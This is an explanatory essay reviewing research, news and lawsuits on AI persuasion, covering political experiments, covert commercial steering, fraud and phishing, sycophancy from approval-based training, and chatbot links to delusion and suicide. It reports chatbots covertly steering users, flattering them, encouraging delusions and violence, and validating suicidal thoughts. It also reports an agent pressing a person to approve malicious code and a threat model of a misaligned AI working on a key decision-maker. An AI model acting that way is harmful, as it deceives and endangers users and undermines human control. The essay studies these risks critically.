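Changing one's mind because of good evidence is normally a sign of good judgement. If a model persuades people by giving them relevant facts, it has arguably not harmed them, even if their views shift a lot. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle (2025) describes the democratic ideal, in which citizens weigh the evidence for different views and accept the better argument. She adds that this works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

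A conversation with a one-sided model doesn't meet that condition, but neither does a campaign leaflet or a barrister's speech. Whether AI makes matters worse depends on what it replaces. An accurate chatbot may be better for someone than the misleading advertisement they would otherwise have watched, but it may not be better than a conversation with a well-informed friend.

The stronger objection is that the reader can't check most of the claims. Persuasion differs from manipulation in giving people reasons they can inspect. A reader can inspect one reason, or five, but 37 claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds. In principle she could look each of them up, but in practice she has to take most of them on trust, and the experiments suggest that she won't notice which are false. The model overwhelms her judgement, though it doesn't bypass it the way a threat or a subliminal image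 would.

Models persuade with evidence, which is only partly reassuring. This does no harm when the claims are true and fairly chosen, and most claims in these experiments were at least true. But citing evidence works nearly as well for a false conclusion. Audiences do little to protect themselves from this, so most of the protection has to come from whoever trains and instructs the model.

A company that can train its model to refuse to promote conspiracy theories can also train it to argue less persuasively for a tax the company dislikes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, influence could shift to the companies that decide which positions those models will defend.

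## Does that persuasion work outside experiments?

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation, and most were paid for it. A voter scrolling through her phone hasn't agreed to one, and a model can't persuade her if she never reads its first message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them.

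Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that people who volunteer for such a study probably don't hold their views very strongly, and that they tend to treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. A door-to-door canvasser first has to get people to listen.

Hackenburg and colleagues, whose models beat the champion debaters, accept much of this. They doubt that it would be easy to get people to keep typing for 14 minutes without paying them. They also point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how well it persuades those who do. If a chatbot persuades one in ten of the 2,000 people who talk to it, it changes 200 minds. A crude advertisement that persuades only one in 1,000 viewers changes 1,000 minds if a million people see it.

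### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool even when they are paying attention. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them, so humans evolved ways of checking what they are told. They compare it with what they already believe, ask for reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and what he stands to gain. Mercier thinks most propaganda and advertising fails when it contradicts what its audience already believes. People do profess false beliefs, but often without acting on them. For example, many Americans said they believed a Washington pizzeria was hiding abused children, but almost none tried to rescue anyone.

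Research on election campaigns supports the same conclusion. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 US field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, post and advertising in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Most voters already know which party they support by the time a campaign contacts them.

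The laboratory results partly fit Mercier's view, because the models persuaded people mainly by giving reasons. But participants hardly noticed which ones were false. The checks he describes work best when a listener knows something about the subject or has dealt with the speaker before, and someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy may have neither advantage.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

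A chatbot that people already use every day doesn't have to compete for their attention. Its owner could have it argue for a policy whenever a user mentioned the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment that tested this with 3,160 participants.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the view the person had held at the start, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

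Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it were roughly 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, meaning about two-thirds of people answered within 25 points of the average, then the hidden arguments would have moved the average by less than one point. The open conversation would have moved it by nine, a shift close to those in the earlier laboratory experiments.

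On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, with the larger shift toward the chatbot's position coming after the open conversation. If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move at most about 14 in 100 people across the line between no and yes. The 21-point shift suggests that many participants began close to that line, or that answers to the yes-or-no question were easier to change than the broader measure of attitude.

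The hidden effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 0.085 standard deviations between two of them, although adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin. Even with the whole margin added, the estimate would be about 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of one open conversation.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This strongly supports the sceptics, since the experiment put the persuader inside a product that people were already using. But the experiment also confirms that the laboratory effect is real. People's views shift a lot when they openly argue with a model, even after weeks of using a chatbot for other things.

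The hidden arguments may have had little effect because economic policy seldom came up. In that case, a chatbot that raised the subject itself might be more persuasive, though it would risk annoying users or making the persuasion obvious. Another possibility is that a few remarks in an otherwise helpful answer don't change minds, which would make the tactic weak however often a company used it. The experiment covered only one policy and did not test eight weeks of open argument.

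A small percentage can still be many people when one company serves much of the public. If the effect really is 1 percentage point, a chatbot with 50 million voters among its users could shift the views of 500,000 of them on one policy, though it would have to do so without any employee, journalist or researcher finding out.

### From 23,000 texts to a few votes

American campaigns tried something closer to the open conversation before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes companies whose agents text voters and converse with anyone who replies. The campaign supplies the material the agent may use. At one of these companies, a second model checks each answer before it goes out.

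Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the service even though he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI". His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7 per cent) had a conversation with the agent. Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, reported more than 3 million texts and more than 35,000 conversations (about 1.2 per cent).

David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, told AFP that about one in 25 participants in the United States and one in ten in the other two countries had switched the candidate they said they would vote for (*AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). At those rates, Parsi's 400 conversations would change the stated vote of 16 or 40 people. Each person who switches between the two leading candidates changes the gap between them by two votes, so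 the gap would narrow by 32 or 80.

Those numbers hold only if people who answer a campaign's text are as persuadable as paid volunteers. They may be less persuadable, because some reply only to complain, or more, because they chose to engage. A few text messages would also have to work as well as the experimental conversations, which typically lasted about six minutes. Some people surely talk for longer, since Vector says that 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply stay for at least an hour. The calculation also leaves out voters whom the texts put off.

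A change of stated vote would then have to last until polling day and lead someone to act on it. About a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month, which would leave five of the 16 people. Rand himself warned that intentions are not votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations can have sizeable effects on what people do as well as on what they think. But the conversations that shift opinion most are not necessarily the ones that lead to action, and those packed with information were less effective at getting people to act.

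Sending more texts would help only in a close race. If a campaign texted all 300,000 voters in a district and got replies at the same rate, it would have about 5,200 conversations and change between 209 and 522 stated votes. That would move the gap between the candidates by 0.14 to 0.35 percentage points before any of the effect faded.

The agents may be more useful for finding out what voters think than for persuading them. Vector's supplier scores each person from 0 to 100 on how much they support the candidate, and campaigns can read the conversations. Parsi's team planned to follow up with human callers, and he called many of the people the system had marked as disagreeing with him himself. If those calls won any votes, the language model would have helped by identifying whom to call, rather than by persuading voters itself.

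### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign deciding how to spend its money will compare chatbots with television or online advertisements. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their framework separates whether people receive a message from whether they accept it, because most experiments measure only acceptance.

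In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots built on Claude models were about as persuasive as videos. In the first experiment, support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants rose by about 13 percentage points whether people talked to a chatbot or watched a video, and about 5 points of that remained after five weeks.

To measure reception, they spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Including about five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in 20 has a lasting effect, each persuaded voter costs about $74. Offering people a dollar to take part made the conversations cheaper, and so did recruiting them through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

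Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaigners how much of an advertisement's experimental effect would remain in real life, where people look away from the screen. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduced the effect from 5 points to 0.05. At five cents a view, that comes to $100 per persuaded voter. The last column of the table shows the results if 14 per cent of the effect remains for both methods.

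| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter, as published | Cost if 14% of the effect survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, through Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |

Simon quotes a cost per persuaded voter of $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for advertisements. But Chen and colleagues assumed that chatbots keep all of their experimental effect outside the experiment, while advertisements lose 99 per cent of theirs. Some difference is reasonable, because a person who is typing replies is at least paying attention. But if advertisements kept 14 per cent of their effect and chatbots still kept all of theirs, advertisements would cost $7 per persuaded voter and the cheapest chatbot $48. Chen and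 colleagues also used an advertising price reported by campaign professionals, which was at least six times what Google's own data suggested. They acknowledge that they may be overstating how well chatbots work outside a survey.

Newer models would lower the chatbot's cost, since Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that these models had become more persuasive than campaign advertisements in survey experiments. But that improvement is much smaller than the uncertainty about how much of the effect remains outside experiments.

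It would also be hard to persuade large numbers of people this way. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade around 5,500. Showing the paid invitation to 130 million adults on Meta might persuade 57,000 voters, or about one for every 2,300 people who saw it. "Persuaded" here means that someone changed their mind about a policy, which may not affect how they vote.

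### Can an election result settle it?

Tadepalli finds no sign of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. He reasons that if the advertisements had worked, they should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

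His argument does count against very large effects. If AI advertising could shift ten points of the vote toward whoever bought it, the party that bought most of it would probably have done better than its polls. Tadepalli also says that campaigns conceded the advertisements weren't very effective.

The test is almost useless for smaller effects, because the economy, the candidates, turnout and polling errors also affect how a result compares with a forecast. The texting calculation above gave a few tenths of a percentage point at most, which a polling error of four points would hide. Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the advertisements. Any votes won early in the campaign would also already have been in the polls, so they wouldn't show up as a gap between the forecast and the result.

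The spending figure also measures the wrong thing, because the experiments that alarmed people involved conversations. An AI-generated advertisement is usually a video or picture that a model helped to make cheaply, and the viewer can't argue with it. In a better test, a campaign would randomly choose which voters get a chatbot's texts and then compare what they do with what the other voters do.

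### Influence operations

Influence operations are organised, usually covert attempts to sway public opinion in a country or group. Governments that run them have money, patience and few scruples, so if language models made propaganda much more effective, these operations should be among the first to benefit.

There is little public evidence that it does. In 2024, OpenAI began reporting on influence operations that had used its models, including some run from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He also mentions that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against American limits on chip exports. He doubts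 that they changed anyone's mind, though this is only his impression.

OpenAI's first report is weak evidence about 2026, because the models have improved a great deal since. A company can also report on an operation only if it catches it on its own service. A more careful group could use a downloaded model, and no AI company would see what it wrote. The scale measures how widely posts spread, not whether the few people who read them believed them.

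Even so, the early failures are what the attention objection predicts. States could already pay people to write posts before chatbots existed, so a shortage of text was never their main difficulty. A language model makes the posts cheaper and perhaps more fluent, but it doesn't by itself give an account followers.

### Fraud needs only a few victims

An election campaign has to persuade a large share of voters, but a fraudster can make a living from very few victims. Suppose he sends a million texts and people reply at the same rate as in Parsi's campaign, giving him about 17,000 conversations. If one in 1,000 of those people eventually sends him $5,000, he takes in $85,000 from 17 victims, whereas 17 votes among a million voters would hardly ever matter. At Chen and colleagues' five cents a conversation, the model costs him $850, though long deceptions would cost more and he also has to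 pay for the texts.

A very low chance of success matters less in the first section's formula when each attempt costs almost no money and each success seriously harms someone. Even if Mercier is right that almost nobody is gullible, a fraudster would still find a lonely or frightened person who believes him.

Models can write the opening message of a scam. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent e-mails to 101 volunteers. An AI system researched some of the recipients online and wrote each of them a personal message, and 54 per cent clicked the link. Messages by human experts did equally well, while a generic one got 12 per cent. The model therefore saved labour but was no more skilled than an expert. However, the participants had agreed to receive e-mails for a study, and clicking a link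 is a much smaller step than sending someone one's savings.

Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. That total includes many crimes that don't involve persuasion, and it doesn't show how much language models added, since fraudsters were stealing billions before they had language models. Fraudsters still need bank accounts and a way to move the money before a bank stops the payment. Those obstacles limit what better writing can achieve, but they protect people much less than the difficulty of winning an election protects democracy.

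### One person who matters

Some decisions depend on a single person, such as an official whose signature is required or an engineer who has a password. Influencing those decisions doesn't require persuading large numbers of people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum essay about future systems, argues that an AI could work on a decision-maker both directly and through his allies, his constituents and what he reads on social media, so that people he trusts would repeat its claims.

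Nobody has shown that this persuasion works outside experiments. In the nearest real case, an agent pressed a volunteer to approve malicious code, and the volunteer refused. But an attacker can approach more than one person. If 50 such volunteers each had a 2 per cent chance of giving in, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would give in would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

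In practice the decisions would not be fully independent, because a volunteer who becomes suspicious can warn the others. Important decisions also often need a second signature. These protections are more dependable than asking people to be careful, because they don't rely on anyone being good at resisting arguments.

### Advertising inside the answer

A shopper who asks a chatbot what to buy has already given it her attention and wants its recommendation. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) tested a chatbot that helped people choose a book. When the researchers instructed it to promote a particular book, 36 per cent of participants switched their choice. Nearly 39 per cent did not realise it was steering them.

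In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had a chatbot promote sponsored products. When the chatbot could promote them however it liked, about 61 per cent of participants chose one. When the researchers labelled the products as sponsored and told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, the share was still 55.5 per cent. The difference could be due to chance.

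A third group talked to a chatbot instructed to hide its intent, and the share fell to 40.7 per cent. Hiding the aim weakened persuasion here, as it did in the eight-week experiment, probably because a persuader who must avoid notice can't press very hard. But a seller can accept a weaker effect more easily than a politician can. Most people care less about which of two similar products they buy than about economic policy, and the sale happens during the conversation, before the effect can fade.

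Whether a warning helps seems to depend on what it reveals. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or an AI made no measurable difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect. The sponsored products are a partial exception, perhaps because a shopper still needs to buy something and a sponsored product may suit her well. Participants steered by the chatbot valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without it.

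Being sold a book one likes is not a serious harm. A concealed recommendation for a loan or a medicine could do far more damage, and a buyer who believed the advice was impartial would have no reason to seek a second opinion.

### People who start the conversation themselves

The attention objection is weakest for voters who go to a chatbot with their own questions. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from researchers at Princeton, reports that between 8 and 40 per cent of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how the survey question is asked. Even 8 per cent is about 20 million people, whereas Vector's 3 million texts produced 35,000 conversations.

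In a Yale study of about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly, 36 per cent asked for help choosing a Senate candidate, according to *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic report in Asharq Al-Awsat. When users had explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent.

The Princeton researchers got a very different result. In the last days before the election, they had 160 people in five states put the same questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts. It made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The Princeton participants sent prepared questions, whereas those in the Yale study talked freely and could explain their views at length, which gave ChatGPT more to match against the candidates' positions. After the election, the Princeton team had participants ask whom they should have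 voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match, usually a Democrat, in 34 of 616 answers.

The same researchers measured whether ChatGPT adapts its political answers to the person asking. Each participant asked every question four times, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Before the election, the answers with memory on leaned slightly (0.10 standard deviations) towards the user's own party, and the difference was mostly in what they emphasised. Answers that lean this way confirm what people already think, so they are unlikely to change many votes.

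Candidates have noticed that voters consult chatbots. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a man running for a transport board near Denver who found that chatbots didn't recognise the race. He got himself and his opponents listed on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that chatbots could find information about it. This was harmless and even public-spirited, but a campaign could use the same method to place slanted material where a chatbot will find it. Voters would then hear the campaign's claims from a source they had chosen themselves.

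A chatbot can also mislead voters when nobody is trying to persuade them. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on tests of seven chatbots and AI search tools, which researchers working for a democracy non-profit ran in October 2026. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9 per cent were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude did worst, with wrong or outdated information in about a third of its answers to these questions. Anthropic objected that part of the testing bypassed the ordinary app, so some safeguards may have been off, but the researchers said that a separate comparison had given similar results. In one case Claude gave a voter in Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones, an error that could stop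 someone who trusted the answer from voting.

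## Can a conversation with a chatbot harm the person having it?

A chatbot can harm people simply by agreeing with them. A voter who gets a wrong registration deadline from a chatbot can check it, but many people bring a chatbot something less definite, such as a suspicion, a grievance or a plan. Agreement can harm them even if they have no malicious intent and the chatbot makes no persuasive argument.

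Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting to get him fired. He tells a chatbot about a meeting they held without him, and it replies that his instincts are good and the pattern is worrying. The reply contains no new information, but he may treat the chatbot's agreement as evidence of a plot.

How far his belief should rise depends on how often the chatbot would have agreed with him if he were wrong. Say he starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance of a plot, which is odds of 1 to 4. He assumes that an honest adviser would agree with him 80 per cent of the time if there were a plot and 30 per cent of the time if there were not. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by 80/30, or about 2.7. After three such conversations the odds are about 4.7 to 1, and he is 83 per cent sure. But if the chatbot agrees with everybody, its agreement is worth nothing, and he should still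 be at 20 per cent. (The sum also treats the conversations as independent, although each one rests on his own account of events.)

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user sycophancy.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers often post-train a model on people's preferences. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a rater picks the better one. From many thousands of these choices, a second program called a reward model learns to score replies so that the scores predict what people will pick. In the standard formula, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

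1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The training software then adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The rater judges how good a reply seems at the time. The procedure doesn't measure whether the reply helped the user, which might take months to find out.

Even a slight preference among raters for replies that agree with the user can have a large effect. Suppose two replies are equally useful, but one takes the user's side and raters choose it 55 per cent of the time. By the formula, its score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. In an idealised version of the training, the odds of the agreeable reply are multiplied by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that used to take the user's side half the time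 would do so 88 per cent of the time.

Those numbers are invented, but OpenAI has described a real case. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because the new version flattered people. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. So a developer can limit flattery by rewarding other things, if it notices the problem and accepts some loss of approval from users.

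### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature. Fortune (2026) quotes a typical human answer from Reddit, which told someone that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

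The study's best-known result is that models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. This seems to mean percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time and the models about 87 per cent, a gap of about 48 points. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases, and the human verdicts never did. Stanford University (2026), where most of the team work, gives 49 per cent as the average for these two sets, which fits gaps of 48 and 51 points. A ratio would be undefined for the Reddit posts, because their human baseline is zero.

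That zero arises because the team chose only posts where readers had condemned the writer. The rates for general advice and harmful acts also leave out every reply that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts clearly did either. The models approved in 47 per cent of those, or roughly one in ten of all the replies. That is still a poor record for statements about deceit and forgery.

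The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic model or one that expressed disapproval of their behaviour.

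| Difference after the sycophantic reply (seven-point scales) | Imagined conflicts | Participants' own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| How much in the right they felt | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Of the participants who received the disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50 per cent of those who received the sycophantic one. The sycophantic reply had as strong an effect whether its tone was neutral or warm, and whether participants believed an AI or a person had written it, although they said they trusted an AI less. Participants who saw the adviser as objective were more strongly affected, as one would expect from the example of the suspicious man.

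Participants also rated the sycophantic replies higher and were about 13 per cent more inclined to return for similar advice. If companies train their models on such ratings, or on how often users return, they reward the kind of reply that left people more stubborn.

The experiments compared a model that approved with one that disapproved. They had no neutral adviser because the team found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler, rather than from flattery making them surer. In the real quarrels, some participants were presumably in the right, so becoming more confident did them no harm. The study also measured only people's intentions immediately after the chat, and it used models such as GPT-4o that developers have since replaced.

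The harm to one person is usually small, perhaps an apology never made, but many people may be exposed to it. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had asked an AI for relationship advice.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse outcomes in chat logs collected from 19 users. Some had answered a call for people who might have been harmed by chatbots, and others came through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of these conversations, 81 per cent were with GPT-4o, although the team couldn't establish which model nine of the users had talked to.

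All the logs showed signs of delusion, which psychiatrists define as a belief that contrary evidence does not change. Nine users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a conscious version of a character. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with it.

The team drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote, and had a language model apply them to every message. The rates are approximate, because the model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78 per cent of a sample of 560 decisions. The paper puts the share of chatbot messages that showed sycophancy above 80 per cent in one place and above 70 per cent in another, perhaps because the lower figure gives each user equal weight. The category is broad and includes restating what the user has just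 said, which good listeners also do. More worryingly, 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages attributed great importance to the user or his ideas. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot also claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as conscious.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10 per cent, or roughly seven. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in 17 per cent of these and encouraged it in 33 per cent, according to the paper's chart and introduction. One passage instead gives 17 per cent for encouragement, possibly by confusion with the figure for discouragement. In one exchange, a man wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI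 girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

Moore and colleagues chose these logs because something had gone wrong, so the rates don't apply to chatbot users in general. The logs do establish that widely used chatbots have encouraged delusions and violence, and they show what the messages looked like. But because the sample leaves out people whose conversations went well, it can't show how many users have conversations like these.

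They also cannot show that flattery caused the delusions. To test that, researchers would have to apply the same labels to the logs of users who came to no harm. If chatbots flattered those users just as often, flattery alone would not explain who became deluded, although it could still be dangerous for people who were already vulnerable. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but the reason is similarly unclear. Romance may keep people talking, or people already inclined to talk for longer may be more likely to become romantic.

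### A planned assassination and the lawsuits over suicide

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle armed and intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. He was psychotic at the time, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. Although the chatbot's replies were approving, it did not give him the aim of killing the Queen. He wanted revenge for a 1919 massacre by British troops in India, and he had tried to get a job that would bring him near the royal family before he began using the app.

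Since then, most of the public cases have concerned suicide, and most of what is known about them comes from lawsuits, in which each side selects the evidence that helps it. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, which raised the question of whether chatbot output is speech, concerned her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to her complaint, he believed he was in love with a chatbot character, and the company neither told her nor offered help when he wrote about suicide. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). They did not publish the terms, so the settlement is little evidence of who was right. Google had said it took no part in designing Character.AI's model (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging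 chatbots harmed teens*, 2026).

Character.AI says it takes safety seriously, and in late 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy, citing legal and regulatory difficulties, among others. The Los Angeles Times article *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the app still had more than 20 million monthly users and the company will close it if no buyer comes forward.

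Adam Raine, who was 16, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to his parents' lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), their suit alleges that the chatbot made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It attributes the death at least partly to his "misuse" of the product, because its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also says Adam told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11 and that people he turned to had ignored him. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

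MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including this one, and put them on hold until they had a trial judge. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists five wrongful-death claims among the eight suits discussed in the request for coordination. The people who died were between 16 and 48, so the problem isn't confined to teenagers.

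Florida sued OpenAI in June, and over two days in October, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs did the same. The states accuse the company of calling its products safe while the products encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In November, Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported a suit against Google alleging that its Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. Survivors of a February 2026 school shooting in Canada have also sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker's plan (Field, 2026, *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*).

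### How many users are in crisis?

The best available figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these were around 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI made the estimates with its own automated tools, and Moore and colleagues advise caution about such figures because these tools can miss euphemisms and misclassify role-play as real distress.

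The estimates count people who are in crisis while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused the crisis. Many would have been in the same state without it. A chatbot is always available and people may tell it things they hide from their families, so users will tell it about many crises that it had no part in.

Medical records provide slightly more direct evidence. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched a large set of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. This is evidence that clinicians see such cases, but 38 is likely an undercount even for the area it covers, because a psychiatrist may not ask about chatbots and someone who never reaches a clinic has no case notes.

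### Cause or coincidence?

Chatbots have so many users that a large number would die by suicide after using one even if chatbots had no effect on their risk. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year. If ChatGPT raised or lowered their risk by 1 per cent, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths. A few dozen lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk, particularly because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

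The details of a case can make coincidence less likely. Chat logs record what the system wrote and when, evidence that researchers studying older media rarely had. If someone wavers and the reply encourages him, it is reasonable to think the reply made a difference, just as it would be if a friend had written it. If a user had suicidal thoughts before using ChatGPT, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did, then ChatGPT did not create the danger, but it could still have made it worse, because sycophancy can strengthen thoughts the user already has.

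The family of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died in April 2026, say he had no history of mental illness. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT led him towards nihilism, and that it alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life 23 days before he died. If their account is accurate, his death is harder to attribute to an earlier illness. But this is one side's account in a lawsuit, and families often don't know what a teenager is going through.

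Even a real effect may be impossible to prove in a single case. Suppose sycophantic replies raised the risk of suicide in some group by 20 per cent. For every 100 people who would have died anyway, another 20 would die. The chatbot would have caused one in six of the group's deaths, but no investigator could say for certain which ones.

Chatbots also help some people in distress. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot built for therapy, and their symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. This comparison favours the chatbot, because people on a waiting list get no attention and know it. The trial also tested a specialised product, so we can't infer much from it about what happens when a lonely person talks to an ordinary assistant. In other research, people had trouble telling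 chatbots' answers from therapists' and rated the chatbots' as more empathetic. These findings don't necessarily mean the chatbots' answers were good for people, since Cheng's participants also preferred the replies that served them worse.

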